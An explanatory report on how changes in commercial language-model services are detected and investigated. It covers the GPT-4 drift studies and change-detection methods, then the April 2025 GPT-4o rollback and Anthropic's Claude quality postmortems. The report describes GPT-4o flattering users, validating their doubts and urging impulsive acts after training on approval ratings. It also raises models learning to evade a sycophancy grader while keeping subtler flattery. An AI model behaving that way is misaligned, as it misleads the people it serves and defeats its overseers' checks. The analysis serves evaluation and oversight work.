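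For the programming task, Chen and colleagues used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that checks programs automatically. They asked for the code only and submitted each answer unchanged. In June, GPT-4 added marks before and after the program that make a chat window display text as code. LeetCode's checker can't run a program with these marks in it, so it rejected the answers. The expanded study added scores for the same programs without the extra text:

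| Model | Unedited, March | Unedited, June | Cleaned, March | Cleaned, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 10% | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% | 2% | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4's programs scored 42 points lower when tested unedited, but 18 points higher when cleaned first. The gain is weak evidence of greater skill because it is nine more problems out of 50, about the margin of error. A company whose software runs the code automatically needs the unedited score, while a programmer who copies code from a chat window needs the cleaned one.

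Formatting also affected other tasks. GPT-4's score on questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia passages rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the software around the model could not read the March version's answers. On a test of giving a yes-or-no answer in square brackets, GPT-4's score fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but capitalised the answer.

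### What a repeated test needs

A tester first has to know which system produced the answers, and a model's name doesn't reliably identify it. OpenAI's API can return a code, `system_fingerprint`, that identifies the configuration used for a response. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, analysed 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two months and concluded that none of the names, including those of dated snapshots, referred to a stable enough configuration. A new code doesn't prove that the answers have changed, but testers should record the code with every result.

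The prompts, settings and scoring code also have to stay the same. Testers should keep the raw answers so they can re-mark them, as Chen and colleagues did with the programs. If a question has only a few possible answers, the test should contain enough examples of each, and testers should report accuracy for each separately.

Running the same version of a model twice measures how much its answers vary by chance. On an opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between March and June. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, only 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed, so randomness explains little of the change. Comparing individual answers can also reveal changes that don't show in the average score. GPT-4's accuracy on a US medical licensing exam fell by only about 4 points, but 12% of its answers changed.

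Finally, the tester should run the same test at the same time on a reference system that can't have changed, such as a model stored on the tester's own computers. If both scores fall, the test is the likely cause. Chen and colleagues had no such reference, but they did test two models. The scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved in opposite directions on primes, which makes a general scoring fault unlikely. Both scores fell on the programming task, and the scoring rule explained much of the drop.

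### Detecting a change from outside

Repeating a full test is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Researchers have therefore developed cheaper methods that look for any change in a model's outputs without measuring their quality. Most apply two-sample tests, like those used for X-rays, to outputs from different dates. *You've Changed* (2025), for example, uses the KS test to compare samples of generated text.

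A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent models the single letter "x" and compared the average log probabilities for the first token of the reply. The method achieved an AUROC of 0.915 on models they had deliberately altered. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Repeating 100 algebra questions gave an AUROC of 0.878 and would cost $332.

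The researchers also monitored 189 endpoints, each one model at one provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, but none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. The main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

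### Border inputs: a method that needs only text

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method for endpoints that return only text. It uses the formula that converts a model's internal score z for each token into a probability, where T is the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

When the temperature T is close to 0, the model almost always chooses the token with the highest score. For most prompts, one token scores well above the rest, so a small change to the model doesn't affect the answer. The researchers look for *border inputs*, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest score.

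Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises one score by 0.05. At T = 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 51.2%, and a tester would need thousands of samples to notice. At T = 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, and a few samples are enough. Exact ties are common in practice, although in theory they should be extremely rare. The researchers attribute the ties to rounding and small variations in how servers process requests.

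The method has four steps:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep five that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of the five prompts 50 times and record how often each first token appears. This is the baseline.
3. At each later check, send each prompt three times.
4. For each prompt, add up the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token and halve the total. Average the results for the five prompts.

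If a prompt's baseline is an even split between two tokens, three identical new answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. An unchanged model will give three identical answers to one such prompt a quarter of the time, but will do so for all five only about once in 1,000 checks.

The researchers tested the method on nine small models whose weights they had altered by fine-tuning, deletion or random noise. The AUROC was 0.90 overall and 0.87 for models altered by a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best existing text-only method had an AUROC of 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year.

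The detection rate depends on the threshold for an alarm, so an AUROC of 0.90 doesn't mean that the method detects 90% of changes. Hourly monitoring involves 8,760 checks a year, so a threshold with a 1% risk of a false alarm per check would produce about 88 false alarms a year. In a live trial, the researchers used a stricter rule and counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four days. This rule reduces false alarms but delays detection and misses brief faults.

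The trial checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public record confirmed one of them, showing that the provider had begun redirecting requests for one Mistral model to a different one on 29 January 2026. Two others may have been similar replacements. The researchers could not calculate a detection rate for live use because they did not know the true history of every endpoint. In a later search, they found border inputs for 78% of 131 endpoints, but they had excluded expensive models, so the figure may not apply to the most capable ones.

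### What an alarm means

Like the drift tests for X-rays, these methods also detect harmless changes. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) sent 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts every few hours and compared the answers. When their system raised an alarm about the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. At another provider, DeepInfra, nearly every check in November triggered an alarm. The endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, triggered none. After an alarm, the customer still has to run the full test.

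Some customers instead want to know whether a provider has secretly substituted a cheaper model. A test for this has to tolerate legitimate differences in settings. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that instructions added by a provider can cause text-based tests to produce false positives for substitution, so it compares which software tools the models choose. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a small change in temperature triggered the test only 8% of the time, and the estimated substituted share was 0.04, compared with 0.53 when the model was different.

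Model substitution is harder to detect when it affects only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test to detect whether a provider is sending a tenth of requests to another model. The test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints with no substitution, so an auditor who relied on a single test could wrongly accuse up to about one in 14 honest providers.

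## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: when tests, user ratings and expert testers disagreed

In April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and started withdrawing it four days later. Unlike the outsiders who retested GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI could examine the new version before release. It used prepared tests, a trial on real users and hands-on sessions with its own experts. The update did well in the tests and the user trial, and OpenAI released it even though some of the experts were uneasy.

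### From rollout to rollback

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT had become sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear, even when it was false or bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

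OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night, as a quick partial fix, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Chief executive Sam Altman said on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that paid users would follow, according to Fortune. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

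### What each check found

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose the update. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. They then compared these in A/B tests, and a version known internally as HH did best.

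In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a random group of users while others keep the old one. Random assignment makes the groups alike, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the new version caused the difference. But the test covers only the results the company records. OpenAI recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

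| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality and usefulness, on prepared prompts | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide | OpenAI mentions no failure |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage in a small group | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
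| Expert hands-on testing | How the model behaves in free conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | – | The release process had none |

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, already prohibited it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but this work was not yet part of the release process.

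Accounts of the testers' warning differ. OpenAI wrote that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both accounts could be true if the formal feedback was vaguer than the internal discussion. The difference matters because overruling a vague feeling is easier to excuse than overruling a warning about behaviour that the company's own rules forbid.

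### Why two good signals counted for less than two

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of response that score highly on several reward signals. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI acknowledged that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. It initially assessed that this reward, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

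OpenAI then evaluated the model in an A/B test that relied partly on the same kind of rating. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, training teaches the model to flatter, and the result looks like an improvement in the A/B test. Choosing among several candidates adds to the problem, because the most flattering of several equally useful versions will tend to win. *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of case reports on AI misbehaviour, describes the incident as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. It bases this diagnosis on OpenAI's public statements.

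Flattery can raise daily return visits too, so they are not a separate check. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, reports on experiments with 2,405 people that Stanford researchers published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were surer that they were in the right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more and were more eager to use it again.

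The loss of information from overlapping measures can be calculated. Suppose two measures estimate an update's quality with errors of the same typical size σ, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. The standard error of their average is:

σ × √((1 + ρ)/2)

Averaging the two measures reduces the error to 0.71σ if their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but only to 0.95σ if ρ is 0.8, so in that case the second measure adds very little. OpenAI has not published the real correlation. A larger A/B test would not have solved the problem, because adding users reduces random error but not the error caused by a shared liking for flattery.

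A second pass/fail check is less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Of 100 hypothetical candidate updates, 80 are sound and 20 are flawed. A check that passes 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones lets through 72 sound updates and 6 flawed ones, so 92% of the updates that pass are sound. Requiring updates to pass a second check with the same pass rates and unrelated errors raises this to 97%. If the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 92%.

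For sycophancy, a good rating may even count slightly against an update. If all 20 flawed updates were sycophantic and users liked 19 of them, 72 of the 91 updates that passed would be sound, or 79%, compared with 80% before the check.

The offline evaluations did not depend on user ratings in this way, but they weren't broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy. Their good results were evidence that the model could still do mathematics and write code.

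How much the thumbs data contributed is uncertain. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI listed several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but separate tests can't reveal a fault that appears only when changes are combined.

### Weighing a few experts against many ratings

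OpenAI later said the release was "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote a commentary on OpenAI's account under the same title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. He thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. But a rule letting any uneasy tester stop a release would also block good updates, and this was a single case in which the testers happened to be right.

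A fair rule would start from how often testers are uneasy about flawed updates and how often about sound ones. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious flaw, and testers are uneasy about 60% of the flawed ones and 15% of the sound ones. After they express unease, the probability of a serious flaw is:

(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 17%

If sycophantic updates do as well in A/B tests as sound ones, favourable A/B results should not lower this figure, no matter how many users gave ratings.

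Whether a 17% chance of a flaw justifies a delay depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If releasing a flawed update does harm H and delaying a sound one does harm D, the company should wait when the probability of a flaw exceeds D/(D + H). If H is ten times D, that threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so the company should wait at 17%. Testers' unease is weaker evidence of a flaw if they often feel it about sound updates. If they are uneasy about 40% of sound updates, the probability of a flaw is only 7%, and the company should release.

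These percentages are invented, and OpenAI would have had trouble estimating the real ones because it had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025) adds that experts may detect subtle changes better than benchmarks or crowds do, but their views of what is appropriate may shift over time and may be a poor guide to how risky an update is.

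Even under the more favourable assumptions, the rule would catch three flawed updates in every 100 and delay about 14 sound ones. That would be a serious drawback if every delay meant abandoning an update, but OpenAI could have held HH for a few days while it investigated. Testers could have saved the conversations that bothered them and compared old and new answers without knowing which was which. If the two versions were equally flattering, the chance that five testers would all independently pick the new one as more flattering is 1 in 32. Such a comparison can confirm that a change is real, but someone still has to judge whether it is harmful.

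OpenAI could also have run a dedicated sycophancy test. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that OpenAI had failed to test for one of the most likely faults, though doing so was not hard. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asked what such tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them.

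Whether a test would have given a warning depends on what it measures. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three tests, which measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, how often it agrees with the user's opinions, and how far it protects the user's self-image. A model can do well on one and badly on another. The third test comes closest to measuring the flattery that users complained about in April, but the first might also have given a warning, since users reported that GPT-4o dropped correct positions under slight pressure.

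### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to:

- add sycophancy evaluations to its release process;
- treat behaviour problems such as deception and poor personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good;
- give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- in some cases, let volunteers try an update before release;
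- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI did not specify how many testers would need to have doubts, or how strong those doubts would need to be, to block a release. It had also said in its first statement that it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. That would help more with flattery that people tire of than with flattery that keeps them coming back.

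The rollback may have only partly fixed the problem. It restored a version from late March, known internally as GG, which OpenAI described as more balanced. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was therefore a poor baseline for sycophancy, because a later version could be less sycophantic than GG and still flatter people too much.

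There is some evidence that OpenAI became quicker to act on warnings. In June 2025, it withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* don't explain what kind of content was flagged, so the withdrawal isn't evidence about sycophancy.

### GPT-5: comparing offline scores with live traffic

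The first published sycophancy scores came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5's main chat model with the latest GPT-4o, both offline and in live use. The offline evaluation gave both models the same fixed messages, chosen because they resembled real traffic and might provoke a bad response. The live measurement used a random sample of responses from early A/B tests.

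| Measurement | GPT-4o | GPT-5 main model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline sycophancy score | 0.145 | 0.052 | 64% |
| Live prevalence, free users | not published | not published | 69% |
| Live prevalence, paid users | not published | not published | 75% |

GPT-5's separate reasoning model scored 0.040 offline and has no live figure. For the main model, the offline and live results both show improvements of roughly the same size. The offline improvement was slightly smaller, but OpenAI published no sample sizes or margins of error, so the gaps between 64%, 69% and 75% may be due to chance. The offline figure is also a reduction in a score, while the live figures are reductions in how common the behaviour was, so they need not match exactly.

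The live results measure sycophancy in replies to messages that users wrote themselves, which the offline test could not do. But they don't show how common sycophancy still was, because a 69% reduction could mean a fall from 10% of responses to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%.

The agreement between the offline and live results is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training, much as it had used thumbs-up ratings in April. Penalising sycophancy is a better aim than rewarding approval, but a model can learn to avoid the flattery the grader detects while keeping subtler kinds. If the same grader, or a similar one, scored both the offline and the live responses, it would miss the subtler kinds in both. OpenAI did not publish enough detail to show whether this happened.

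One remedy is to keep some of the checks out of training. OpenAI did this in some of its tests of a later model's resistance to misuse, where half the prompts came from an automated attacker that had not produced any training data, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For sycophancy, the equivalent would be a grader not used in training, or people labelling a random sample of live responses.

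### Later measurements inside and outside OpenAI

Many users soon had the opposite complaint about GPT-5, that it was cold. OpenAI restored access to GPT-4o, then made GPT-5 warmer. BGR's *AI Personality Changes* reported the company's announcement that internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy, which means it was now checking for sycophancy when it changed the model's tone. But the pressure to please users continued. In October 2025, a memo to staff set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

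OpenAI's next system cards also compared offline and live results for related problems. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covers emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, but has no sycophancy score. Both GPT-5.1 models did slightly worse than their predecessors on emotional reliance in offline tests. In early live measurements, the Instant model also appeared worse, with low statistical confidence, but the Thinking model was better, with high confidence.

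OpenAI explained that its offline conversations are close to a worst case because they are typically very long and their earlier turns contain bad behaviour from past models. A model could therefore do worse on those conversations and better on ordinary ones. The live figures have wide margins of error because bad responses are rare and A/B tests are small. For example, if one response in 10,000 is bad, a group that receives 50,000 responses will have about five bad ones. Even if a new version doubled that rate, the increase to about ten could be due to chance.

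This weakness affected a release decision in March 2026. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on offline self-harm tests, but online testing found no increase in bad responses. OpenAI released the model and said in its *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) that it would investigate the disparity. The online result gave some reassurance about typical use, but without a large sample it could not rule out harm in rare, severe cases. OpenAI has since tried to predict before release how often a model will fail in live use, with a method it calls deployment simulation.

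Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked for advice about their lives. A grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% about spirituality. The rate was 18% when people pushed back against Claude's answer. A test with few personal questions or objections could therefore miss most of the problem.

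Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship conversations and retested them on real ones in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. If Opus 4.6 was one of those earlier versions, part of this gain could come from how the conversations were chosen, since a model looks worse on cases selected for its own mistakes. Claude models also graded the responses in training and measurement, although staff checked a small subset of the measurement grades by hand.

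Outside comparisons avoid some of these conflicts. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested ten models on personal and workplace conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was in the middle, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most. Personal conflicts tended to produce more sycophancy than workplace ones, which fits Anthropic's finding about relationships. The study did not include GPT-4o or GPT-5, so it can't confirm the improvement OpenAI reported between them.

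Outsiders can't easily check that improvement. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and the most recent dated version available to developers is from November 2024, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Researchers therefore have no fixed copy of the April update or the March version that replaced it.

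## Degraded Claude responses in 2025 and 2026: tracing complaints to system changes

In August 2025 and again in March 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. Outsiders like the researchers who retested ChatGPT can establish that a model's behaviour has changed, but Anthropic had to work out which of its own changes to the system was responsible. It traced the first complaints to faults in its servers and the second to changes in the software around the model, and both searches took weeks.

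### Three faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that overlapped in time. (Anthropic's models come in three sizes: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from smallest to largest.)

| Fault | Dates | Models | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August to 4 September, later on some cloud platforms | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
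| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | not published |
| Compiler error in choosing likely words | 26 August to 4 September (Haiku) or 12 September (Opus) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | not published |

The first fault arose while Anthropic was preparing servers for conversations of up to a million tokens. From 5 August, the service mistakenly sent some ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to those servers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available servers, and many more requests were misrouted as a result. The problem was at its worst during one hour on 31 August. Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds were much less affected. The share of requests misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

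The fault affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Even at the initial rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 messages would have had a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted, if the risk was independent for each message. In practice, the routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. Some users therefore had a whole session of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

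The second fault was a misconfiguration of servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer. Replies to questions in English might contain Thai characters, and code might contain obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was harder to find. Claude picks each token at random from the most likely ones, up to a combined probability of, say, 99%. Suppose the four most likely tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3.5% and 0.5%. The first three add up to 99.5%, so the model picks among them and takes the first about 90% of the time. Sorting the probabilities is slow when they are spread over many chips, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method. An error in the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method drop the most likely token. In the example, the model would then pick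 the 6% token about 60% of the time.

Engineers had seen signs of this error before the complaints began. In December 2024, they noticed that the most likely token occasionally disappeared, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed what they took to be the cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper error. Whether that error appeared depended on how many requests a server processed together, and even on whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic could not reproduce the error on Sonnet 4 but undid the August change there as a precaution.

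### Why the search took weeks

Anthropic resolved a fault in June 2026 much faster than the misrouting of 2025. According to its *Elevated errors across many models* (2026), about 10% of requests to its Sonnet and Opus models began to fail at 17:23 UTC on 16 June. Anthropic posted a public notice six minutes later and resolved the incident within about two hours. In the terminology of *FailureAtlas* (2026), this was a "loud" failure, because it produced error messages that ordinary monitoring counts. The misrouting was a "silent" failure, in which the server reports success but the answer is bad. At its peak, it affected a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests than the share of requests that failed in June 2026, yet Anthropic took 30 days to deploy a fix.

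Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and engineers tried the new version. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For instance, it may write a faulty line of code, correct it after running the program, and still pass the test. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It did not run them continuously on the live service, so they were unlikely to detect a fault in how that service distributed requests.

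Anthropic also released changes to a small "canary" group first. Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements for this: a way to deploy a change to part of the service, a way to judge whether the change is good or bad, and a release process that uses that judgment. Anthropic has not explained why its canaries missed the faults, but the weak point was probably the second requirement, judging the change. A silent fault leaves error rates normal, and quality scores from a small group are too noisy to reveal a problem that affects few of the group's requests.

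User reports began in early August but at first looked like normal variation in feedback. By late August there were enough to prompt an investigation, but they described different symptoms on different platforms because three faults were active at once. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's load-balancing change.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the search further. They limit how and when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the bad answers or rerun the prompts behind them. But an analyst can count complaints by model, server type and software version without reading the conversations, using only a record of where each request went. An automated grader could also score conversations and report only the totals, as the FAMOS service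 does with X-rays.

### How dilution hides a severe fault

The pass rates in this example are invented. Suppose Claude handles 90% of requests well, and a fault cuts this to 70% on the requests it affects. If the fault affects 0.8% of all requests, the average pass rate falls by 0.008 × 20, or 0.16 percentage points.

To work out how many test items it takes to detect such a fall, an analyst first sets the risk of a false alarm, here the usual 5%, and the power of the test. A power of 80%, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) treats as the minimum for an adequate test, means that the test will detect a real change of the given size 80% of the time. If the analyst compares two separate groups of items, with pass rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs this many:

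n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

| Requests tested | Pass rate before and after | Fall | Items needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, with 0.8% affected | 90% and 89.84% | 0.16 points | about 556,000 |
| All, with 16% affected | 90% and 86.8% | 3.2 points | about 1,570 |
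| Affected requests only | 90% and 70% | 20 points | about 59 |

The formula divides by the square of the fall, so a fault that affects a twentieth as many requests takes about 350 times as many items to detect. This is why a better average score would have helped little in early August 2025.

Slicing avoids the dilution. If the company records which type of server handled each request, a random sample of about 7,400 requests will contain about 59 misrouted ones. The analyst doesn't know beforehand to check server type, but checking 50 slices, with a Bonferroni correction for the extra comparisons, raises the number of items needed in each group only to about 128, roughly twice as many as before. With sticky routing, a test that sends all its questions in a single session may reach only the healthy servers, so testers should open many separate sessions.

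Testers can also use fewer questions if they ask the same ones before and after a change. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares results question by question with a form of McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one version of the model passes and the other fails. Suppose that out of 10,000 questions, 60 change from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by only 0.3 percentage points, but if the two versions were equally good, the chance of at least 60 of the 90 changes being losses would be about 1 in 1,000.

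The number of questions required depends on how often results flip by accident. When Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged model, or moved it to different hardware or serving software, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the results flipped, even at temperature 0. If 1.3% of results flip by accident, detecting the 0.16-point fall would take about 45,000 questions instead of 556,000. The reduction is smaller when the model chooses its words more randomly. For comparisons between different models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a median reduction by a factor of 2.15 across 40 pairs.

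Kübler and colleagues also found a way to shorten a test. In a benchmark of 12,032 questions, 5,604 gave the same result in all ten trial runs. Without those questions, the test would still have captured 86% to 89% of the flips in two compressed versions of the model.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The second episode affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes the complaints to three changes:

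| Change | Dates | Who met it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Prompt limiting length | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

The effort setting controls how long Claude reasons about a task. Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays on most tasks. Anthropic therefore knew about the loss from testing and had judged it acceptable. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the decision. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. The lower default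 left the model itself unchanged, but Anthropic deliberately accepted slightly worse answers in return for speed.

The second change was meant to make resuming a session cheaper. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic intended to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. Claude kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself.

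The same bug forced the servers to reprocess text that they would otherwise have retrieved from a cache of already processed text. Anthropic believes that this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. Counting cache failures by software version might have exposed the bug sooner than any quality score, because it doesn't require anyone to judge an answer.

Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displays reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

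The third change added an instruction to the system prompt for Claude to write no more than 25 words between uses of software tools and no more than 100 words in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had revealed no loss of quality.

The dates in the table divide the period into five parts:

| Period | Changes in force |
|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Lower effort |
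| 26 March to 6 April | Lower effort, deleted reasoning |
| 7 to 9 April | Deleted reasoning |
| 10 to 15 April | None |
| 16 to 19 April | Length limits |

A user who complained of shallow answers on 20 March and one who complained of forgetfulness on 8 April had encountered different faults. A third who had chosen high effort and never left a session idle would have noticed no problem until 16 April. Together, such complaints looked like what Anthropic called "broad, inconsistent degradation", with no clear starting date. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its staff's own use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported weeks of backlash from users.

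Some of the evidence came from outside the company. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had begun to edit code sooner, with less research and shallower reasoning. This is consistent with both the lower effort setting and the deleted reasoning. To tell their effects apart, an analyst would also need to know each session's effort setting and whether the user had left it idle.

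### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Anthropic found the harm done by the length limits through ablation. Engineers removed individual lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each removal, using a broader set of evaluations than they had run before the release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic restored the earlier prompt on 20 April.

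A 3% drop is within the range that noise can produce. Anthropic did not name the evaluation or publish its size. If the pass rate fell by 3 points from 70%, the formula above gives about 3,800 items per version to detect the drop reliably. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at tasks from one coding benchmark and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points from run to run. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on another coding benchmark between test computers with the most and the fewest resources. Running a broader set of evaluations also makes it more likely that one of them will drop by chance.

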